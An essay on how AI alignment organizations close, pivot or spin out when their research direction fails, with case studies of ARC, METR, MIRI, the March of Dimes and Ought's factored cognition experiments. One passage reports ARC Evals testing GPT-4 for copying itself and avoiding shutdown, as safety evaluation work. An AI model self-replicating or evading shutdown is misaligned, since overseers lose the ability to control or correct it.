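# Closing, Redirecting or Spinning Out Alignment Organizations When Their Research Direction Fails

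## What can happen to an alignment organization when its research direction fails?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people in charge of them. Many alignment organizations began when a founder thought of a way to attack the problem, found donors to fund it, and hired a few researchers to try it. A line of work built on one main idea like this is called a research direction, and its promise is usually the organization's rationale, the reason its founders give for its existence. Some of these ideas have since failed, stalled or lost their importance. By then the organizations had staff, a reputation and sometimes enough money for several years. Some of them closed, while others moved on to different work.

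Alignment research groups can end in different ways. Nonprofits such as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California, are funded mostly by donations. A university institute, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened at Oxford in 2005, depends on a host institution that employs the researchers and controls their contracts. Companies that build AI have their own safety teams, which they can dissolve without closing anything else. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists groups at Google DeepMind for interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and for preventing loss of control, among others. Startups have investors who expect a return. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a chronology of 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, puts venture investment in these startups at about $268 million.

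Philanthropic grants pay for much of the alignment work done outside companies and governments. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which gave about $409 million for AI safety in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). On the bulletin's rough figures, that is more than twice what the other funders it lists gave together, so a nonprofit that loses this donor may struggle to replace it. Some groups reduce that risk by raising money from several donors, as the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI did for the sum announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Public funding has also grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a fund that offers researchers up to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports that the fund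 holds more than £27 million, about £5.6 million of it from OpenAI.

Grants like these usually run for a fixed term. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, another nonprofit, is for more than $70 million over two years. A grant lapses at the end of its term unless the funder renews it. The effect on the recipient depends on its reserves, the money it holds for future spending, which organizations usually state in months or years of costs. A group that spends $2 million a year and has $3 million in the bank can continue for eighteen months after its last grant ends. It may use that time to look for a new donor or a new idea, or it may carry on as before.

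### Five things that people call failure

ARC is a useful example because its leader has put odds on its success. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021 and returned as its executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC*, his explanation of that decision, describes ARC's plan. ARC wants to explain why a neural network behaves as it does in training, in terms of the network's internal workings. It would then use those explanations to predict the network's behavior in new situations, and use the predictions to improve the network's training objective.

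The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behavior, so a computer search could do it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

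Anyone who founds an organization on odds like these should expect its research direction to fail. Christiano defends the gamble on the grounds that success would matter a great deal, and that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of them would succeed. That is a good argument for starting ten such organizations, but it doesn't address what the nine that fail should do afterwards.

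There are at least five ways to lose, and people use the word "failure" for all of them.

The plainest kind of failure is when researchers show that the idea does not work. ARC, for example, might discover that explanations are far harder to find than the behavior they explain. Christiano calls ARC's bet falsifiable and thinks that, if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months. But researchers can only refute a precise claim, and not every part of a research direction has one. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the hope of finding a method for noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons. Nobody has yet turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside. An idea that vague can last for years without anyone proving it wrong.

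Progress may also be too slow for the time that researchers think remains. A sound idea might yield its answer only after the systems it was meant for are in use. Because this failure depends on a forecast, it can happen to a team whose research is going well. If the expected date of very capable AI moves five years closer, a ten-year program can become too slow even if all its results have been good.

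An organization can also be overtaken by AI progress or by a larger laboratory with more people and computing power. Sometimes its idea becomes widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety direction and became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it and its close relatives in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The counts come from keyword searches and are only a proxy, but no one would now need to found a small nonprofit to promote the method. In other cases, the problem becomes less pressing. Christiano presents ARC's approach as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and puts the chance of that at 20–30%. If those methods keep working, there is much less reason to develop the backup, however good ARC's mathematics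 is.

A donor or a host institution may withdraw. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by wealth from a cryptocurrency exchange, made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money even though their research had not changed.

Finally, people lose interest, fall out with a co-founder or find more urgent work. Christiano still spends some time advising governments and AI developers, and may do more of it again later. A group of three often cannot replace someone who leaves, while a large institute usually can.

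Only the first three are failures of the research direction. A closed organization looks from outside as if its idea was refuted, even when it closed because a donor went bankrupt or a founder left. An organization's survival is also poor evidence that its idea was good, since reserves and a loyal donor can keep a stalled program going.

In practice, a lack of money and a failing research direction are hard to separate as causes. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoning agents, became too abstract to convince donors once work on large language models took over the field. On that account, the direction's loss of promise would have caused the visible loss of funding. But a shortage of money can also make a direction look as though it stalled by itself, because a team without enough money publishes little for years. Distinguishing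 the two cases requires knowing whether the researchers would have continued with secure funding, which public records seldom establish.

### What becomes of the organization

An organization closes when it stops operating, whether or not its legal entity survives. It first winds down by ending contracts, settling debts, passing on assets and, in the better cases, publishing what the staff learned. Some organizations stop most of their work but keep the legal entity in case they want it again, which is usually called dormancy. A dormant organization counts as closed for as long as nobody is working there.

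A pivot is a change of research direction or main activity inside an organization that keeps its name, money and leadership. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest agent foundations organization, pivoted in 2024 from technical research to communications and policy. A spin-out transfers a team, product or program into a new, separate organization. Staff can also move without forming a new organization. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved the members to other divisions, as Çıtak reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026).

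Two questions sort most of these outcomes: did the research direction end, and did the organization end?

| | The organization ended | The organization carried on |
|---|---|---|
| **The research direction ended** | Closure or dormancy, often with a transfer of staff: Ought | Pivot: MIRI |
| **The research direction continued** | Closure after a grant lapses or a host withdraws, with staff taking the work elsewhere: FHI | Spin-out of a second program: ARC |

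"Ended" in the rows means that the organization itself gave up the direction. If it meant that nobody still publishes on it, the top row would be almost empty, because research directions tend to fade or merge into others. FHI is not in the top row because it did not close over a change of mind about macrostrategy, the broad study of humanity's long-term risks. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats the closure as the symbolic end of macrostrategy, which would put FHI one cell higher, but a field can lose interest in a subject while the institute that made its name on it still believes in it.

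A lapse in funding can lead to any of the four outcomes. It may barely affect an organization with other donors, while a group with a single donor and no reserves may have to close within weeks.

### METR's separation from ARC

Spin-outs are the easiest of these outcomes to mistake for a sign that something went wrong, because a team leaves and the parent shrinks. Nothing had obviously gone wrong at ARC before its spin-out.

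Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, joined ARC in 2022 to start ARC Evals, a team that tested what the newest AI models could do. The work had little in common with ARC's theory. When OpenAI asked for tests of GPT-4 before its release, the team checked whether the model could make money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down, and concluded that the versions it tested did not appear able to replicate on their own. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced its plan to leave ARC on September 19, 2023, and the new nonprofit, named METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), on December 4. The December entry describes the team's time at ARC as an incubation period, which suggests that it left as a stage in its growth rather than because of a quarrel or a failed experiment.

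Donors seem to have taken it that way. Ten months after the separation, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for the organization, part of some $38 million for a joint project with the research institute RAND. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR takes no funding from AI companies, although they let it use their models for free. It now investigates incidents and reviews companies' risk reports as well as testing models.

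ARC also continued its own theoretical research after its evaluations team left. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes about fifteen months of progress around the Matching Sampling Principle, the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method can estimate a typical network's average behavior from its internal numbers at least as well as running it on many sample inputs would. ARC has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network, but the theory may still fail.

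On September 25, 2023, six days after ARC Evals published its plan to spin out of ARC, the board of Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off Elicit, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected Ought's own operations to be minimal for the next few years. ARC Evals became a nonprofit, while Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that raises money from investors. In both cases a team left its parent for a new organization, which by itself is weak evidence about whether a research direction has failed. What the parent keeps is better evidence. ARC kept a research team and a research question it was still pursuing, while Ought kept mainly a stake in the new company.

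### Do organizations persist beyond their rationale?

The only available count is rough, but it suggests that organizations more often survive than close. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 14 closures and changes of focus between 2005 and mid-2026. Only three are closures: the university institute FHI, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the donor FTX Future Fund. None of the three was an independent nonprofit founded on a single alignment idea.

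This is weak evidence for a general rule. Ought is not among the three, so the count apparently leaves out dormant organizations, and a chronology can easily miss a group of two or three people who stop without announcing it. Many organizations are also too young to have had time to fail. The same chronology lists 24 foundings in 2024 alone, and there will be more. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

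If the pattern is real, though, a skeptic about new organizations could argue that a funder who wants to test an idea should pay an existing group to do it, because if the idea fails, the grant lapses and the work ends. A new organization, on this view, will have employees and a board who want it to continue, and they will look for a reason to continue and probably find one. Meanwhile, the organization will keep using donations and the time of researchers who could be working on something better.

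The reply is that a team which has learned to work together may be worth more than its first idea, and that closing it would break up the team just when its members know most about what does not work. Which side is right depends largely on whether organizations choose their second direction because it is the best use of the people and money or because it lets them stay open. It also depends on whether grants to existing groups really lapse when the work disappoints. The two questions to examine in the cases are therefore whether alignment organizations tend to persist beyond their rationale and, where they do, whether that counts against founding them.

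## Why do organizations often outlive their original purpose?

Researchers outside AI have studied both questions for decades, mostly in charities, businesses and government agencies. Few of the organizations they studied did research, and fewer still rested on one idea that could turn out to be false, so the findings apply only roughly to alignment organizations. The findings suggest who keeps an organization open after its purpose is gone, and what harm that can do.

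### The March of Dimes

The best-known case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that achieved its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in 1938 to fight polio, a viral disease that crippled thousands of people, mostly children. He put a former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. O'Connor built a network of 3,100 county chapters, according to Baghdady and Maddock's *Marching to a Different Mission* (2008), and raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts, partly through an annual campaign called the March of Dimes. The foundation paid for research, trained health workers and helped patients with their medical bills.

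In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the foundation's grantees, began developing a polio vaccine. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors waiting to hear that his car was obsolete, as the foundation would be if the vaccine worked. He hired Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. In early 1954, more than a year before anyone knew that the vaccine worked, Glasser brought in two survey teams. Gallup polled 2,000 Americans on what they knew about the foundation and which other health problems mattered to them. Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. The answers suggested that the foundation could probably move into other health work if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. O'Connor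 decided that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new program. An essential one was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, which would suit a charity that relied on small donations. Glasser considered old age a huge public health concern, but the leaders rejected it. O'Connor thought the public would see it as welfare, the chapters would find it dull and the research had no clear path. They also rejected mental illness, partly because nobody knew what the volunteers could usefully do about it. Arthritis and birth defects looked more promising because both could disable children and called for rehabilitation similar to that for polio.

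The foundation had volunteers and a knowledge of viruses to offer, and a cause that could use neither would have gained little from its help. Looking for a disease that suited them therefore made sense, even if a cynic would say that the foundation was trying to stay in business.

O'Connor announced the new program in July 1958, three years after the vaccine trial succeeded. The charity shortened its name to the National Foundation and added arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system to its work on polio. The new program did not revive donations, which had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and fell for ten years. O'Connor noted that they declined along with polio. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor ended that aid in 1960. Many volunteers found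 the decision wrenching, and more of them left than headquarters had expected.

The recovery came after the foundation narrowed its aims. In 1964 it handed arthritis over to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation, leaving birth defects as its main cause. Virginia Apgar, the anesthesiologist who devised the Apgar score for newborns' health, had joined to run the research on birth defects and was touring the country to explain them to the public. In the 1965 campaign, contributions rose for the first time in a decade, but they did not return to their 1954 level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. By 2008 the charity had taken the name of its old polio campaign and had revenues of more than $244 million. Nonprofit Quarterly later reported another long decline in fundraising, along with cuts to research.

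Sociologists call this goal succession, the adoption of a new goal by an organization that has reached or abandoned its old one. David Sills studied the March of Dimes while its leaders were still choosing their next cause, and *The Volunteers* (1957) helped make it the standard example. MIRI's change of purpose in 2024 is a case from alignment, though MIRI abandoned its old goal, whereas the March of Dimes had reached its own. A vaccine is about the best evidence a charity could offer that its staff deserve a second project, and an organization whose research direction has failed has nothing comparable. Polio donors could also see that the disease was disappearing, while alignment donors have no similar measure of whether a problem has been solved or whether a group has stopped making progress on it.

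### What keeps an organization open

Closing an organization hurts its employees far more than anyone else, because they lose their salaries and colleagues and may have to move. A donor who keeps paying for a stalled project may never notice the loss. Employees also write most of the reports that donors rely on to judge how the work is going, and those reports can favor continuing even when they are written in good faith. Glasser's job was to find the foundation a future, so he was poorly placed to judge whether it should have one.

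People may not notice that they are defending their jobs. *Organizations as Action Generators* (Starbuck, 1983) argues that organizations mostly act without much reflection, then come up with problems and opportunities that justify what they were already doing. On this view, a group whose researchers are good at building datasets will tend to conclude that the field needs more datasets. But Starbuck also thinks that organizations change too little and that nearly all of them disappear.

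Leaders have a further motive to continue if they chose the failing course themselves. The evidence usually cited is an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students played an executive at a company with falling earnings and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. Half then saw figures for the next five years in which their chosen division recovered and the other declined, and half saw the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked. For comparison, other students made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first.

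*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had made the first choice and watched it go badly put 64.8% of the new money back into it, compared with 46.0% for those who had watched it go well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment, and the common explanation is that people spend more on a bad decision to prove it was a good one.

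The finding has held up poorly. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, in which the money went to advertising or product design instead of research. In five of the seven, students who got bad news reinvested less than those who got good news, and the other two differences were not statistically significant. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's scenario into Polish and also analyzed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had picked it. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

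The experiment also could not show that anyone made a mistake, even if it replicated perfectly. Staw showed that people treated the two situations differently, but the students had no way to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, they could rationally have justified either choice. The founder of a research organization has much more to defend than a choice made a few minutes earlier, after years of work and with a public reputation at stake. But the founder also knows far more about the work than any outsider, and may have good reasons to continue that are hard to put in a grant report. Funders should therefore be careful about diagnosing escalation in a founder who asks for two more years.

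Donors could correct for all this if they could see results, but often they can't. A company whose product stops working finds out when customers stop buying it. A charity's donors pay for something that other people receive, and donors to basic research may wait ten years to learn whether it produced anything. They tend to rely on the organization's reputation, which comes from its earlier work. A reputation can also tie an organization to its old purpose, as O'Connor found when the public kept thinking of his charity as the polio foundation. The name probably helps more than it hurts with a small circle of expert donors, because they are more likely to ask what the same people could do next.

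Reserves let a charity keep operating without showing results by a deadline. Its leaders also gain no money by closing early, because a charity may not pay its surplus to owners and normally has to pass what is left to another charity when it closes. *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector* (Harrison and Laincz, 2008) models this restriction and assumes that charities care about things other than profit. In the model, both features lead charities to stay open despite results that would make a company close.

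### Permanently failing organizations

In *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker (1989) distinguish how well an organization performs from whether it persists, which most people assume go together. The quality of management has a lot to do with performance. In their theory, persistence depends on the often competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public.

A permanently failing organization survives because it is useful to people who don't depend on its doing well. Suppose a factory loses money every year. Its owners want to close it, but the workers want to keep their jobs and the town wants to keep the money the workers spend there. If the workers and the town can prevent the closure but cannot make the factory profitable, it may go on losing money for decades.

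A nonprofit has no owners. Its donors come closest, but although they can stop giving, they cannot sell the organization, shut it down or take back its reserves. Only the board can close a nonprofit against the wishes of its staff, and a board that the founder picked may not want to. So the theory suggests that nonprofits are more prone to permanent failure than firms.

The theory is harder to apply to a research group than to a factory, because everyone can agree that a factory is losing money, while alignment researchers disagree about which research directions are promising. A group that looks permanently failing to one researcher may look patient to another.

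### How long agencies and charities survive

If these pressures were overwhelming, organizations would almost never close, as political scientists long believed of government agencies. Herbert Kaufman tested that belief in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those of 1973, and found that only 27 of the older agencies had gone. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts this at about 15% and notes that Kaufman admitted his sample leaned heavily toward survivors. Many of the agencies he sampled performed basic functions of the state.

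A bigger flaw in the method was that an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear on neither of Kaufman's lists. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) avoided this by following every agency that entered the US government's official manual between 1946 and 1997, except advisory commissions, multilateral agencies, and educational and research institutions. Of these 426 agencies, 251 (59%, although the article prints 62%) had ended by the close of 1997.

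Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it and all its functions disappeared, or if its name, location and function all changed while its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. For example, Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency in 1995, but most of its employees and tasks moved to the US Geological Survey. Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* mentions a Council on Economic Policy, created in 1973, that an Economic Policy Board absorbed a year later. Lewis's count therefore often gives little indication of whether an organization's work ended along with it.

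Boin and colleagues studied a smaller, less typical group, the 63 federal organizations created in Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. About half lasted no more than 12 years, while 20 lasted at least 50, and few closed in between. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Early closure was also common among Lewis's agencies. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of termination peaked about five years after an agency's creation. An agency that survived its early years could last a very long time, regardless of what happened to its purpose. For example, the US government set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress did not eliminate it until 1995.

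Charities seem to close less often than most of these agencies did. Harrison and Laincz found extremely low exit rates in the tax returns of US public charities from 1989 to 2003, in every part of the sector and throughout the period. Charities opened less often than service businesses, but so few closed that their number grew nearly three times as fast. New charities were also much more likely to survive than new firms in services or manufacturing. *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth* (2025), which covers a longer period, puts openings at 4–5% of the sector each year and closures at 1–2%. It concludes that the sector keeps growing because so few organizations leave, rather than because too many start.

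The table gives yearly rates to make the studies easier to compare. For the agencies in Lewis's study and the New Deal organizations, the rate is the number of closures divided by the combined years the organizations existed. For Kaufman's sample, it is the steady rate that would remove 15% of agencies in fifty years.

| Study | Organizations | Closed by the end of the study | Closures per year |
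|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US federal agencies existing in 1923 | 15% by 1973 | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 US federal agencies created 1946–97 | 59% by 1997 | 3.8% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organizations created 1933–36 | 75% by 2007 | 2.5% |
| *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth* | US nonprofits | Yearly rates only | 1–2% |

Kaufman's figure is less than a tenth of Lewis's, and much of the gap probably comes from which organizations each of them excluded. The nonprofit closure rate is low. If 2% of charities closed each year, two-thirds would still exist after twenty years.

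Averages like this overstate a typical alignment group's chance of survival. Harrison and Laincz found that the risk of closing falls as a charity gets older and bigger, and most alignment groups are young and small. Tax data can also overstate survival, since a charity that has stopped working but still files returns may be counted as surviving.

The larger difficulty is that none of these studies recorded whether an organization's original purpose still made sense. A food bank that is still open after forty years hasn't outlived its purpose, because people are still hungry. The figures show that nonprofits are durable, but not that they persist after their rationale has gone. To test that, someone would have to find organizations whose purpose had clearly ended and count how many closed. The March of Dimes would be one of them, but one case can't show how often organizations outlive their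 purpose, and people are more likely to have heard of the charities that carried on.

A writer at Econlib responded to Harrison and Laincz's results by suggesting that nonprofits would do more good if more of them closed, since closures would be a sign that donors were moving their money to groups that work well. This is plausible, but a low closure rate could also mean that donors choose carefully to begin with, or that organizations change what they do when their first approach fails. Whether it is good for them to change course depends on how valuable it is to keep a working organization.

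### When is it worth carrying on?

Much of what makes an organization useful does not depend on its original goal. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as learning through routines that build on their own history. In a research group, these might include a way of reviewing one another's experiments or a sense of which results to distrust, and nobody can hand them over in a document. Members also know each other's strengths and are used to disagreeing with each other. Outsiders' trust takes years to earn, and an AI company is more likely to let a group with a good record test an unreleased model than a new one. Even the legal entity has some value, since a new charity has to obtain tax-exempt status, open a bank account and find a board before it can pay anyone.

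These savings must be weighed against the possibility that the second goal is worse than the one a new team would choose. Suppose a new team would produce nothing in its first year and then one unit of good work a year. An existing team switches immediately to a second direction that suits its staff but is worth 20% less, so it produces 0.8 units a year. After *t* years, the existing team has produced 0.8*t* units and the new one *t* − 1. The new team catches up after five years and then pulls ahead. If the second direction is worth half as much, the new team catches up after two years.

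The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for keeping an old team together gets stronger the less time there is. People who expect very capable AI within a few years should be more willing to let a good team find a new project, even a somewhat worse one, but much less willing to wait while it looks.

The usual objection is that when an organization closes, its people take what they know to other groups, as the staff of many of Lewis's terminated agencies did. Individual skills survive closure, but the team loses its habits of working together, its name and its legal entity. How much this matters depends on the kind of work. Theorists who mostly write papers alone probably lose little by splitting up, while a team that runs large experiments on shared software would lose more.

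Income is better evidence than survival that an organization was right to carry on, but how much better depends on who gives the money. Old donors may renew out of loyalty, so support from a new donor who compared the new project with the alternatives is stronger evidence. It would also help to know whether the leaders seriously considered closing, and whether they considered any options that their own staff could not carry out. If every option relied on the existing staff, the leaders were probably looking for work to give them.

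The most direct way to test whether an old organization's experience helps with its second project is to compare its results with what newer groups achieve on the same problem for the same money. Such comparisons are rare, partly because organizations that change direction tend to choose problems with little competition. That can be a good reason to choose a problem. Glasser looked for health problems that national agencies were neglecting, and birth defects were one of them. Arthritis already had a national charity, which resented the newcomer, and the American Rheumatism Association complained that having two organizations would confuse the public and duplicate work. The same staff, with the same reasons for wanting the organization to survive, picked both causes. Birth defects probably needed the organization, but it gave up arthritis after six years.

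## What became of Ought after its factored cognition experiments?

Like the March of Dimes, Ought had to find a second project, but its staff did not know whether their first idea had succeeded or failed. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a researcher at Stanford, founded Ought in 2016. He recalled in Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research* (2024) that he had first tried a startup to build reasoning tools for people, but decided the technology wasn't ready and set up a nonprofit research lab instead.

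Ought's research direction was factored cognition, the idea that people can answer a hard question by splitting it into small steps, each judged by someone who sees only that step. This matters for alignment because developers train AI systems partly on people's judgments of their answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. No overseer could check a conclusion that a system drew from ten thousand scientific papers. But if the system had to set out its argument in steps that a person could check individually without knowing anything else about the subject, enough overseers could supervise a system that knew far more than all of them.

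Two well-known alignment proposals, amplification and debate, assume that people can judge parts of an argument correctly without understanding the whole. In amplification, which Paul Christiano devised before he founded ARC, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person who knows less than either system picks the winner. Ought set out to test the assumption behind both. The AI models of 2018 could not reason well enough to take part, so people played both the AI systems and the overseers.

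Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave Ought $525,000 in 2018, $1 million in 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, part of the case for the first grant was that Christiano, whose judgment it trusted, liked Ought's plan. Christiano was then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, but he was also a donor to Ought and a member of its board. Such overlaps are common in a small field, but Open Philanthropy was relying on one of the idea's inventors to evaluate it.

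Open Philanthropy planned to check on Ought once a year, with questions about hiring, research progress and changes of plan. None of them covered what result would count against factored cognition. Open Philanthropy knew from the start that Ought might move toward practical applications, depending on how the research went. Its grants were for general support, so Ought could spend them on either research or applications.

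### Checking arguments about movie reviews

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, its last report on experiments with human judges. In the experiments, an expert, who was an Ought employee, read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, with a claim tree that had the main claim at the top, a few subclaims supporting it, and short quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined each step.

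For each judgment, a judge estimated how likely the claim in one step of a tree was to be true, without reading the review. At the top of the tree, judges estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Lower down, they estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes for and against it.

Ought made three versions of each tree. At depth 0 the judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they saw it with quotes, and at depth 2 they saw one step of the full tree, which had about four steps on average. The team built 51 trees and got enough judgments to analyze 49 of them, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

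At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed, so the team combined their estimates by taking a set percentile. The step counted as valid if the result was above a set threshold. For estimates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step would fail at any higher threshold. A low percentile gives more influence to the most skeptical judges. Under a weakest-link rule, a tree passed only if all its steps did. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, presumably because an overseer who approves a bad argument from a powerful AI system does more harm than one who rejects a good argument.

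For each depth, the table shows the results from whichever settings accepted the most true claims, among those where more than 80% of accepted claims were true. The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a judge saw | The claim alone | The claim with quotes | One step of a longer argument |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
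| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51 at depth 2, so 0.69 is a modest improvement. The team had also chosen the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, which would make almost any method look better. Other settings gave lower accuracy on the same judgments. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave 0.59. The median with a threshold of 75% gave 0.55, and four in ten of the claims it accepted were false.

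### Why the experiment settled so little

The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 shows only that people judge a claim better with some evidence than with none. It has little to do with factored cognition, because each judge at depth 1 saw the whole undivided argument, a claim with quotes for and against it. If factored cognition works, dividing a longer argument among judges who can't see one another's steps should help further. At depth 2, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one than at depth 1. Ought acknowledged that this did not show a difference between the two depths, and some of the depth 2 judges had also seen more text.

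With the 25th-percentile setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could only quote the review, so they had no way to point out this gap in the argument.

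Other false claims were hard to reject because the evidence against them was spread across the whole review. One reviewer called a group of activists rich kids angry at their parents, which makes it plausible that they were in high school, but they were immature adults, and one was a college graduate. Ought described the pattern with probabilities. The false claim has a probability above 0.6 given only the quote, but below 0.1 given the quote and the full text. Often no 200-character quote corrects the impression as well as the full text does.

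A supporter of factored cognition can blame the experiment's design for all of this. Ought proposed letting the second expert make arguments instead of only quoting, training the judges better, and using bigger trees with simpler steps. A skeptic can answer that people need to see a whole argument to notice what it leaves out, and that simpler steps would show each judge even less of it. The experiment could not settle this dispute because Ought had not yet tried any of these changes. Settling it would have required testing whether accuracy kept rising as the trees got deeper. Ought wanted to show that trees of depth 5 were more reliable than trees of depth 2, and eventually to check claims about whole collections of books.

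Ought never reported such an experiment. Owain Evans, one of its directors, had announced the January results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Around 2023 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often comments on alignment proposals, asked under the post whether this was the final update. Dai found the experiments inconclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up and what that implied for methods based on factored cognition. By September 2025 nobody had replied there.

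In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said that choosing a task for the experiments had felt about as hard as designing the method. The team could have used essays, exam questions or forecasts instead of movie reviews. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method did not work or a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings also seemed to depend so much on the task that they might not apply to any real use.

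That explains why the team stopped, but not what other researchers should conclude. Stuhlmüller seems to have remained unsure. In a later forum comment, he asked whether negative results on debate came from showing judges so little context or from the design of the experiments. His own experiment had left much the same question open. A final report, even an inconclusive one, would have helped anyone deciding whether to try again, but alignment programs often end without one.

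### From experiments to a research assistant

Ought could have afforded another attempt. According to ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, which collects the charity's tax filings, Ought spent $1.2 million in the year to February 2020 and ended the year with $3.8 million, enough for more than three years at that rate.

Ought turned to forecasting and built Ergo, a software library for combining people's predictions with those of statistical models. The team then decided that forecasters mostly lacked good research and reasoning rather than software, and dropped Ergo too. At the start of 2021 it decided to build a product, which became Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find scientific papers, answer questions about them and summarize their findings. Language models were beginning to handle the kind of small steps that Ought had paid people to do.

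Ought said it was building a product because real users would supply the tasks its experiments had lacked and quickly show the team what worked, and because its staff liked building things. Jungwon Byun, who joined in 2019 and whom Stuhlmüller considers a co-founder, later told Latent Space that she and Stuhlmüller were both product people at heart. In her view, research helps people only once someone builds it into a product, so it was more direct to make the product themselves.

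Some readers doubted that this was still alignment work. At the 2022 session, one asked why Ought's approach was better than working directly on alignment. Another, Yonatan Cale, said that an AI system that could plan its way through vague, complicated problems was exactly what people feared. A reader of Ought's 2022 plan for Elicit asked whether the team should put less effort into a commercial product and more into designing safe systems.

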